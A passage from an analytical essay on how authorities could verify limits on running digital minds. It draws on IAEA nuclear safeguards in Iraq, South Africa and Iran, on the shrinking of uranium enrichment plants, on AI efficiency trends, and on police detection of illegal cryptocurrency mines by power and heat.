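Most of these reforms have a plausible counterpart for digital minds. Owners could report a data centre when they decide to build it, and inspectors could have the right to inspect any part of the site at two hours' notice. Environmental sampling has no obvious counterpart, because unless an accelerator keeps a record, one that ran a mind yesterday looks the same today as one that ran a weather model.

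If a country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency can draw this "broader conclusion" if it has finished its evaluations and "found no indication" of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere. Without the protocol, it can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA explains that it needs both agreements to get enough information and access to offer credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists.

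The evaluations take years. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* reports the broader conclusion for 32 of the 75 countries with both agreements. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA drew it for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63. A country can fail to obtain the conclusion without having done anything wrong. Ukraine did not receive it because the war kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although they found nothing in the country to suggest a violation.

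### What a clean search is worth

The broader conclusion that "all material remained in peaceful activities" is inferred from "we found no indication". Whether that inference is reasonable depends on how likely the inspectors were to find an indication if there had been one. By Bayes' rule, when a search with detection probability *d* finds nothing, a suspicion of *p* falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), as in the earlier example of a search for one hidden mind.

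Suppose a country has a 10% prior probability of having a hidden programme, and a search has a 90% probability of detecting one that exists. Out of 1,000 such countries, 100 have a hidden programme and 900 do not. The search finds 90 programmes and misses 10. That leaves 910 countries with clean results, so the probability that any one of them has a hidden programme is 10/910, or about 1.1%.

For Iraq before 1991, *d* in the same formula is close to zero, because inspectors who saw only two or three facilities at Tuwaitha had almost no chance of noticing magnets at Tarmiya. A 10% suspicion therefore stays at about 10%, however many of these inspections find nothing. Repetition helps only if a later search can find what an earlier one missed. A second, independent search with a 90% detection probability would lower the 1.1% to about 0.1%, while a second search of the same buildings would leave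 it almost unchanged.

The detection probability, *d*, is hard to estimate. The published wording of the broader conclusion gives no figure for it, and nobody can calculate it from past successes alone, because nobody knows how many programmes inspectors missed. An authority looking for digital minds could estimate it somewhat better by hiding its own test machines from its inspectors and counting how many they find. This would probably still overstate *d*, because real violators have more time and stronger reasons to hide their machines well.

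Careful inspectors limit negative findings to what they checked. In Iraq, they investigated claims of an underground facility. Their report to the United Nations concluded that the evidence they had gathered did not support the claims at that site, but it did not say that Iraq had no underground facility.

### Missing records in 2003

Before 1991, outsiders trusted clean inspections of Iraq too much. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake by treating Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed its weapons as evidence that it still had them.

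Iraq caused much of the uncertainty about its weapons by secretly destroying most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and with poor records. Its past nuclear programme was better understood. The IAEA reported that by the time inspectors left in December 1998, it had a "comprehensive and coherent picture" of that programme and had dismantled it. But when inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq could not document what had happened to all the chemical and biological weapons it had once made. For example, an Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but said he could not exclude the possibility.

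The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which they then set up to search the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. But over the following years American troops came across roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs. These were left over from before 1991 and were not a sign of an active programme.

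Missing records are evidence of concealment only if they are more common among those who conceal than among those who do not. Suppose 90% of governments hiding weapons would have gaps in their records, and so would 80% of governments that had destroyed their weapons hastily and in secret. An analyst who starts at 50% and then learns of the gaps should move to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

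The percentages are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives nearly the same answer. Analysts in 2002 had good reason to start with a high estimate, because Iraq had lied so extensively in 1991. They went wrong by raising it much further because of the gaps, and by giving too little weight to months of inspections at hundreds of sites that found no stockpiles.

Owners of digital minds could easily end up in Iraq's position. Someone who shuts down an unlicensed mind, erases the stored copy and scraps the computer has complied with the law, but has no way to show it. A deletion log is weak proof, since the owner could write one without deleting anything. This suggests that a licensing law should require a witness whenever an owner retires a licensed mind or the hardware it ran on. The authority could then punish an owner for failing to have a witness, which it can prove, without claiming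 that a hidden mind exists. It would have to accept some permanent uncertainty about anything destroyed before the law took effect.

### A cooperative country with an old plant

South Africa is a better test of what inspectors can establish about the past, because it wanted them to succeed. It built seven nuclear explosive devices (Kelley 2023, writing from direct experience of the inspections) and secretly dismantled them by 1991. In 1993 it voluntarily declared the programme and invited the IAEA to every site connected with it.

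Inspectors still had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. They had begun in 1991, when the country joined the NPT, by reconstructing the output of an enrichment plant that had opened in the 1970s. The uranium-235 that went into such a plant should equal the amount in its product, waste and losses. At first the figures did not balance. The IAEA needed about two years of work on the operating records before it could call the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced, and checks on the waste went on longer.

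An honest operator's records could be identical to those of an operator who had kept back enough uranium for a bomb. A plant that processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium takes in about 711 kg of uranium-235, and around 400 kg of that may end up in the waste. If the operator's old measurements of the waste were off by 6%, the error would be about 25 kg, which is one "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

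Old computing records would have the same weakness if they mainly record electricity use. Suppose a data centre has drawn 100 MW for ten years, with a meter accurate to 1%. The error could conceal 1 MW for the whole period, and even full cooperation from the present owner would not make the old readings more accurate. That 1 MW is enough for 10,000 subjective years of low-estimate minds, or ten subjective years of one high-estimate mind.

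### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 until February 2021. Since then the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges, and has said that it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared activities until Iran applies the protocol again. Inspectors kept visiting the declared plants until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing them. The United States attacked three of the plants on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

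The IAEA estimated that, on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 that its goal was to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month and that a check was already overdue.

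Inspections resumed at the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025 and later at four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but not at the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped once more. When the IAEA reported in June 2026, the only recent inspection had been at Bushehr, whose three units are among 22 declared facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that as of November, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

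Satellite images provide very little of the missing information. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. An image can show that a lorry came and went, but not what it carried. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the first strikes, and inspectors were due there the next morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

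Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. Its foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), complained that the IAEA had not named them as the main cause. Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Western governments answer that nothing technical prevents a visit. Whichever side is right, the lack of access leaves the same gap in the IAEA's knowledge, and after Iraq in 2003 nobody should treat that gap as proof of a bomb programme.

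The IAEA has lost *continuity of knowledge* at the bombed sites, the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. Without it, they have to measure everything again. Suppose they return and find 380 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium. The missing 61 kg could contain about 37 kg of uranium-235, roughly one and a half significant quantities. It might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it before or after the strikes. Inspectors would then face the kind of question they could not settle in Iraq.

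Confidence from earlier checks also declines without monitoring. Suppose that after a clean search there is still a 1% chance that a country has a hidden programme, and that in each month without monitoring there is a 1% chance that it starts one. After 17 months, the time from the first strikes on Iran to November 2026, the chance that it has a hidden programme has risen to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^17, or about 17%.

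A gap in monitoring would do more lasting damage to the search for hidden minds than to the search for hidden uranium. If inspectors find all 440.9 kg of Iran's uranium, they will have good evidence that Iran did not use it during the gap, because uranium that has gone into a bomb is no longer in the store. Running a mind does not use up an accelerator. Inspectors who return after 17 months to a hall of 1,000 H100s may find every chip in place and still be unable to rule out that the chips ran 1,000 low-estimate minds throughout, for a total of about 1,400 subjective years. Without records from the chips, no later inspection could establish what they had run.

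### Many possible violators

A 1% chance that a country is hiding something may be tolerable for one country, but it is less comforting across the 75 countries for which the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 2025. If the chance were 1% for each country, independently (an illustrative figure, not the IAEA's), the chance that at least one was hiding something would be 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%.

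Households would make this far worse. Suppose a country has 100 million households, each with a computer that could run a low-estimate mind, and one in 100,000 is secretly running one, for a total of 1,000 hidden minds. Testing every household is unrealistic, but suppose the authority does it, with a 90% chance of detecting a mind where there is one. It finds about 900. Each household that passes then has about a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a mind. That is ten thousand times lower than the 1% that seemed tolerable for a country, but across 100 million households it still means about 100 hidden minds.

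If the cap exists to protect elections or wages, the 100 remaining minds hardly matter and the search has succeeded. But if the cap is meant to protect the minds themselves, 100 victims remain and the authority does not know where they are. With a false-alarm probability of only 0.1%, the search would also require about 100,000 households with nothing to hide to convince an inspector of that, which Iraq could not do. Fewer than 1% of the households that triggered an alarm would have a hidden mind.

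To be 90% confident that no hidden minds remained, the authority would have to reduce the probability that any given household had one to about one in a billion. If that probability started at one in 100,000, the authority would have to search every home in the country with a test that catches 99.99% of hidden minds.

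## Uranium enrichment and the shrinking size of hidden plants and hidden minds

A search with a 90% chance of finding a hidden mind becomes less likely to succeed if hidden minds shrink. Nuclear inspectors have already faced this problem with uranium enrichment plants. In the 1940s, the best-known plant was one of the largest buildings in the world. By the 1960s, engineers could do the same job in a large room.

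### From forty-four acres to a cafeteria

The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through a porous barrier. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter and faster, so they get through slightly more often. One pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043 at best. To turn natural uranium into 90% uranium-235, an operator has to raise that ratio about 1,260-fold, and

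1.0043^n = 1,260 gives n ≈ 1,660.

Even a tiny diffusion plant therefore needs at least 1,660 stages in a row, each with its own pump and barrier. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

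A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. One machine can multiply the ratio by about 1.3, so around 27 stages are enough. Kemp writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

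Cochran quotes more exact figures from Marvin Miller, also of MIT. Miller's plant makes 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, roughly one significant quantity, on less than 100 kW and about 500 square metres. That takes 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Miller assumes 1,000 machines that each use about 150 kWh per SWU, so the average power is

5,000 × 150 / 8,760 ≈ 86 kW,

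where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Commercial diffusion plants used about 2,400 kWh per SWU. At that rate, a diffusion plant with the same output would draw

5,000 × 2,400 / 8,760 ≈ 1,370 kW.

The gap is smaller than the contrast with Oak Ridge suggests. Centrifuges cut the power needed about sixteenfold, and 1.4 MW is only a little more than one digital mind would draw at the high estimate. Oak Ridge was enormous partly because it produced far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Centrifuges did more to shrink the smallest plant worth building, since a country that wanted very little enriched uranium no longer needed well over a thousand stages. Even diffusion plants could escape detection, though. Argentina secretly built a small one at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and surprised other governments by announcing it in 1983.

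Miller gives other reasons why centrifuge plants are hard to find. The machines work under vacuum, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out for distant instruments to detect. They also reach full production within hours of starting up, while diffusion plants take months. And a country can shrink its secret plant considerably by feeding it low-enriched uranium from a declared one, because that uranium needs less further enrichment.

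An owner of digital minds could use the same trick. Compressing a large AI system into a small one takes a lot of computing, but the owner might do it openly in a licensed data centre, as ordinary research. The hidden machine would then only need to run the small version.

### How Western agencies found Fordow

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. The plant, Fordow, was a set of halls inside a mountain near Qom. American officials believed that Iran had written to the IAEA only because it had learned that the site had been discovered. Iran replied that the old 180-day rule on new plants still applied to it, and that it wanted a protected site in case somebody bombed its main plant. When inspectors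 visited in October, they found construction well advanced but no centrifuges. Enrichment began at the end of 2011.

The agencies never published all their evidence. Officials later said that satellite images had revealed tunnelling at a military base, which could have had many purposes, and that secret sources, including informants, had helped establish what the tunnels were for. Power draw and uranium dust provided no clues, because the machines had not arrived and no uranium had entered the halls.

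Fordow's size then counted against Iran, because it suited making bombs much better than fueling a power reactor. The halls had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would have produced perhaps 3,000 SWU a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU for a year's fuel, so the plant would have taken over thirty years to enrich that much.

The owner of a hidden hall with thousands of accelerators would run similar risks, because builders, suppliers and staff would know about it and someone might notice the digging. Almost none of this applies to one mind on one accelerator, which needs no tunnel or staff. Its small size also isn't suspicious, as it would be for an enrichment plant too small to fuel a reactor, because a single accelerator has many innocent uses.

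### Kemp's case against supply controls

Most efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons restrict access to technology, such as by banning the export of centrifuge parts. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this approach has probably reached the end of its usefulness. Nearly all states could develop the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help, and export controls can only stop a country that needs imports. Kemp also reviewed past centrifuge programmes and, as MIT News reports, found that existing policies would not have stopped them. He considers secret centrifuge programmes extremely difficult to detect. If countries can build the plants without help or detection, the remaining option is to reduce their motives for wanting a bomb.

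The gas centrifuge's early history supports the claim that small teams can build one. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* how American agents intercepted the engineer Gernot Zippe in 1956, after the Soviet Union released him. Zippe repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, and that work led to new centrifuges in the United States and Europe.

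Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees with Kemp in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but describes Kemp's conclusion as a call for governments to keep their supply controls, rely on them less and do more to influence what states want. Jenkins doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

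Other work gives some reason to doubt the argument. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and that inspectors and spy satellites kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. They also report an argument by the political scientist Montgomery that complexity, weak institutions and a lack of hands-on knowledge slow down states that try to adopt new technology. A country may therefore fail to build a design that it could master in principle. Allison and Herzog doubt that these obstacles will last, since AI may supply much of the missing expertise.

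An enrichment plant also needs uranium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, notes that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol would not ensure that inspectors discover every undeclared activity. Lyman concludes that inspectors must make sure nobody diverts material from declared plants to hidden ones.

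I find Kemp's claim about capability more convincing than the one about detection.

 

Intelligence agencies found Fordow more than two years before it enriched anything, though one success proves only that detection is possible.

The first step of Kemp's argument currently fails for digital minds. Almost any state can make a 1960s centrifuge, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the most complex machines TSMC depends on, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Supply controls on new accelerators could therefore work much better than controls on centrifuge parts. But they would do little about the chips already in circulation, of which the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, and they would lose much of their value once a mind could run on a few of those.

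Reducing the motive to cheat would also be harder with 100 million households than with fewer than 200 governments, because diplomats cannot negotiate with each household. Cheap licences would remove one reason to cheat, but they would not deter an owner who wanted a digital mind to abuse.

### Chips, algorithms and memory

How fast minds shrink depends on the energy efficiency of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of memory that fits on an accelerator. These improve at very different speeds.

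Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. Past gains in speed also came partly from cutting the numbers used in AI arithmetic from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

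Algorithms have improved faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked only at models that anyone may download and run, since competition keeps profit margins on them low, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year.

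In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months. The 13-fold rate reflects better chips, better algorithms and changes in what companies charge. Chips account for a modest part, since Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year.

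Memory has grown most slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which has data up to 2023, accelerators' memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which they can read that memory) each double about every four years. Some recent chips have exceeded this trend. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory, 3.6 times as much as the H100 from 2022.

### How long the shrinkage would take

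To run on the 1 kW of a single accelerator instead of 1 MW, the high-estimate mind has to become 1,000 times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, that takes

t = ln(1,000) / ln(g) years.

| What improves | Gain per year | Years from 1 MW to 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.4-fold | 20.5 |
| Chips and algorithms together | 4.2-fold | 4.8 |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 2.7 |

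The last row treats a fall in price as an equal fall in electricity use, an assumption that favours the violator. Even so, the range makes drafting a law difficult, because a mind that fills a small data centre could fit on one accelerator before the next election or not for two decades.

All three rows leave out memory. At one byte per synapse, the high-estimate mind would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. If capacity doubles every four years, its synapses will fit on one accelerator in about 41 years, or in about 17 at the B300's faster pace. In the 13-fold case, one accelerator could do the arithmetic after 2.7 years, but at the slower pace of memory growth the synapses would still need about 780. Memory would then set a minimum size for an emulated brain that more efficient processing could not reduce, as the 1,660 stages did for a diffusion plant.

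Memory bandwidth also matters, and Epoch AI notes that it often limits how fast today's AI models run. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading every synapse of the high-estimate mind a thousand times a second would take about 30,000 H100s. The assumed 1,000 is realistic only if the software reads a synapse only when a signal arrives. At an average of one signal a second per synapse, about 30 H100s would have enough bandwidth.

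### Why a fixed brain may shrink more slowly

Engineers who want to reach a benchmark score with less computing power may use any system that reaches it. They can replace a large model with a small one that works quite differently, even if the small one has lost everything the test does not cover. An emulation, however, has to preserve one particular person. A smaller system that passes the same exams may be a capable mind, but it would not be that person.

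The 13-fold rate is also an average, and the decline slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies charge a premium for a new ability until competition removes it. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern on the science test, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A human brain is a fixed target, so the slower rates are probably the better guide once emulation works. At 1.7-fold a year, a thousandfold reduction takes 13 years.

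The computation needed for emulation could still drop suddenly. On Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a model that follows each small compartment of every neuron needs 10,000 times as much arithmetic as one that follows only the spikes. If researchers began with the detailed model and then learned that spikes were enough, the arithmetic required would fall 10,000-fold as soon as somebody rewrote the software. The memory required would fall only slightly.

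AI systems with morally relevant interests could follow the faster trend more closely, since they don't need to preserve anyone's synapses. But benchmarks measure ability, and a small model that matches a large one's score may lack whatever gave the large one its interests. In that case, less computing power is needed for the ability but not for a mind with interests.

The human brain runs on about 20 W, so a mind can run on very little power. According to Epoch AI, an H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second per watt. Running the low-estimate mind on 20 W would take chips about 36 times as efficient, which are 11 years away if efficiency improves by 40% a year. The high-estimate mind would need a 36,000-fold improvement, or about 31 years at the same rate. Physical limits on heat do not rule out these gains, but the brain does not prove that silicon chips can achieve them, because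 it stores the strength of each synapse where it is used, whereas chips use much of their energy moving data back and forth.

### What a fixed threshold would miss

Suppose a law requires owners to declare any installation large enough to run one high-estimate mind. Lawmakers could set the limit at 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW or 1,000 chips. The table shows how many minds an owner could run just under each limit five years later. It assumes that memory does not limit the number of minds and that chips become 1.4 times as efficient and 1.6 times as fast each year. The speed figure is also from Epoch AI.

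| Limit in the law | Minds under the limit if algorithms stand still | Minds under the limit if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 | 240 |
| 1 MW | 5 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 chips | 10 | 2,500 |

A limit set in H100-equivalents stays useful the longest because faster chips count for more, but it still fails if algorithms improve. For emulations, a limit on total memory might work for longer because, after five years of the slower memory trend, 1,000 new chips would have room for about two emulations, regardless of speed.

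Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but they would need to know how small a mind has become. A violator with a secret compression method has no reason to tell them. Public trends could also mislead them. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers keep building bigger ones. An official who studied only the newest minds would conclude that minds were growing, while owners of old stored copies needed less hardware every year to run them.

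Revisions to the limit may also come late. Allison and Herzog model a race in which concealment tools improve steadily while detection tools improve in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern has real precedents, including the Additional Protocol. If lawmakers revised the limit only after each scandal, the hidden population could grow several hundredfold between revisions.

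Lowering the limit also increases the number of sites the authority would have to register and inspect. If all 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 were still in use, they could make up at most 20,000 installations of 1,000 chips. With a limit of one chip, there could be up to 20 million sites, nearly all of them doing lawful work.

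## Illegal cryptocurrency mines: finding computers by power and heat

If a law required owners to register every suitable chip, some owners would ignore it, and the authority would have to find their machines by the electricity they use and the heat they give off. Utilities and police already search this way for hidden computers that criminals use to mine cryptocurrency. Mining machines make trillions of guesses a second as they compete to add the next entries to a currency's shared ledger, and the winner earns new coins. Electricity is a major cost, so a miner who steals it can profit when one who pays for it could not.

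Mining machines could not run a digital mind, because their chips perform only one fixed calculation. But each machine draws 2 to 3.5 kW around the clock, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025), so hiding one should be about as hard as hiding two or three digital minds at the low estimate of their power use.

### Malaysia's raids

Mining is legal in Malaysia for anyone who pays the power bill and taxes. Between 2020 and August 2025, the authorities found 13,827 premises mining with stolen power, which cost the national utility 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, according to energy ministry totals in Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) covers the police campaign, and *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*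 (2026) gives the exact count as 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026. That averages about 25 machines per raid, which would draw 75 kW at 3 kW each, as much as 75 digital minds at the low estimate of 1 kW per mind.

*Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* (Weeks, Chan and Ismail) describes how the police look for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Drones fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses to find unexpected heat, and officers on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents have also complained of strange bird sounds, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. The miners move often and install heat shields.

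Some sites do not last long. *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that when police raided four rented premises in the state of Johor in July 2026, the 71 machines inside had been running for about a month. The ministry's totals suggest that a typical site lasts longer. The average loss per site was about 330,000 ringgit, which buys 660,000 kWh at an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour. A 75 kW site would take about a year to use that much. The estimate is rough, since the raids and the losses come from different counts and a few huge sites could pull up the average. If it is about right, 75 low-estimate minds at such a site would each have lived for a year before the site was found.

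### Iran's missing machines

Iranian consumers pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce, which makes mining very profitable. Tavanir, the state power company, seized more than 240,000 illegal machines in three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) puts the seized machines' combined draw at about 800 MW and cites estimates that three times as many were still running.

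If those estimates are right, three years of searching had found a quarter of the machines. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* reports a lower total from the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor, who counted 427,000 machines, over 95% of them unlicensed. If that total excludes the seized machines, the share found rises to about 37%. Either way, the chance of detection is poor. If a search had a 25% chance of detecting a hidden mind that was there, finding nothing would lower a 10% suspicion only to 7.7%.

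An internet outage during the 2025 conflict with Israel gave Tavanir another way to estimate the total. Miners need an internet connection, and when it failed, national electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW. Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. That estimate is probably too high, because a war also closes offices and factories. Even so, 2,400 MW would run 2.4 million digital minds at the low estimate of their power use, almost ten times the number needed to overturn the election in the earlier example. An outage would not expose these minds, because they can run without a connection.

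The outage also didn't show where individual mines were. To find them, Tavanir relies heavily on the public and pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for a tip. In Ahvaz, residents complained when 108 machines in an abandoned factory caused voltage drops across the area. Smaller sites cause less trouble for neighbours. In Alborz province, officials shut down 26 mining farms between March and June 2025 and seized only 168 machines, an average of six or seven per farm.

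Iran continues to search for illegal mines. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (The National, 2026) reports that the deputy energy minister was still pointing to rewards for tips in June 2026. In August, *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reported that police had seized another 7,556 machines. On 2 December parliament approved an article of a bill under which unauthorised miners would lose their equipment and pay two to four times the value of the energy they used (ПРАЙМ, *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей*, 2026).

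### Kazakhstan's protected mines

Illegal mines in Kazakhstan have been much larger. Over three days in February 2022, officials stopped 34 sites with a combined capacity of 202 MW (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*). The average site had a capacity of about 6 MW, enough to run six digital minds at the high estimate of their power use. A later round of inspections halted 106 operations, including one owned by the brother of the country's former president (Forkast, *Ex-Kazakh president's brother busted for illegal crypto mining*).

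Some sites of this size ran for years, though they should be easy to notice. Three residents of Astana, the capital, set up a mine in 2022 and passed it off as an engine processing centre. Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation* reports that it ran for two years, used as much electricity as a residential district and held 1,257 machines. At 3 kW each, the machines would have drawn almost 4 MW.

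The utility may also be part of the scheme. Power companies in East Kazakhstan secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and social facilities for two years, according to Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms*. The article gives the amount as more than 50 megawatt-hours and compares it to the yearly use of a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people, which only makes sense if the unit should be megawatts. An authority that relied on those companies to report suspicious loads would not have learned about this one, which was large enough to run 50 minds at the high estimate.

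Prosecutions are few. Kazakhstan's financial police have opened 17 criminal cases since the start of 2024, over about 1.3 billion tenge ($2.3 million) in losses to the state, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Kazakhstan counts $2.3M in losses to unlicensed mining activities since 2024*.

### Where the electricity goes

Energy is conserved, so the electricity that enters a computer has to leave it in some form. A computer lifts nothing and stores almost no energy. A little leaves as light, sound and signals on a cable, and nearly all the rest becomes heat. A low-estimate mind therefore warms a room exactly as much as a 1 kW electric heater. (Reversible computers, which reuse the energy in their signals, could in principle give off far less.)

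Fans usually carry this heat away in moving air. The air flow they need is

power / (density of air × heat capacity × temperature rise).

Air weighs about 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and warming each kilogram by 1°C takes about 1,000 joules. If the air warms by 10°C on its way through the machine, removing 1 kW of heat takes 0.083 cubic metres of air a second, which a kitchen extractor fan can move. Removing 1 MW, the high estimate for running a mind, takes 83 cubic metres a second, enough to replace all the air in a small house every three seconds.

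An owner can delay releasing the heat, but not for long. A day's heat from a mind at the low estimate of power use would warm a tonne of water by about 21°C, and the next day the owner would need another tonne of cold water.

A building's heat indicates how much power it uses but not what it uses the power for. In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at all hours, the building had obvious wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat, which growers' powerful lamps also produce. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. Inspectors who searched for digital minds by heat would likewise raid cannabis farms, bakeries and pottery kilns by mistake.

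### Balancing a feeder

Utilities can also look for stolen power in their own measurements. A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation to hundreds or thousands of customers. The utility measures what enters the line and what each customer uses. It also estimates the technical losses, the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat along the way. Then

unexplained use = supply − metered use − technical losses.

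Each of these terms has an error, and together the errors determine how small a theft the utility can notice. Suppose a feeder supplies 5 MW on average, and the meter at the substation has an error of 0.5%, or 25 kW. Random errors in customers' meters largely cancel out, but a shared bias might leave an error of 24 kW. If technical losses are 5% of supply and engineers know them to within a tenth, that adds another 25 kW. Independent errors combine as

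√(25² + 24² + 25²) ≈ 42.7 kW.

To keep false alarms at 5%, the IAEA's old limit, the utility must ignore any gap smaller than 1.65 times the combined error. To have a 90% chance of exceeding that level, a real theft must be larger by another 1.28 times the error. The smallest load that the utility can count on noticing is therefore

2.93 × 42.7 ≈ 125 kW.

A 1 MW mind running on stolen power would be eight times larger than this. Even dozens of 1 kW minds would be invisible. A typical Malaysian site, at 75 kW, would show up on this feeder only about half the time. The percentages are illustrative, but they help explain why police need drones and tips. In the Ukrainian region of Zhytomyr, a man ran 90 kW of mining equipment in a rented workshop from October 2024 to June 2025, with a remote-controlled device that could stop the meter from recording, according to *The organizer of the mining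 farm "cheated" electricity for UAH 2.3 million*, by the Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine.

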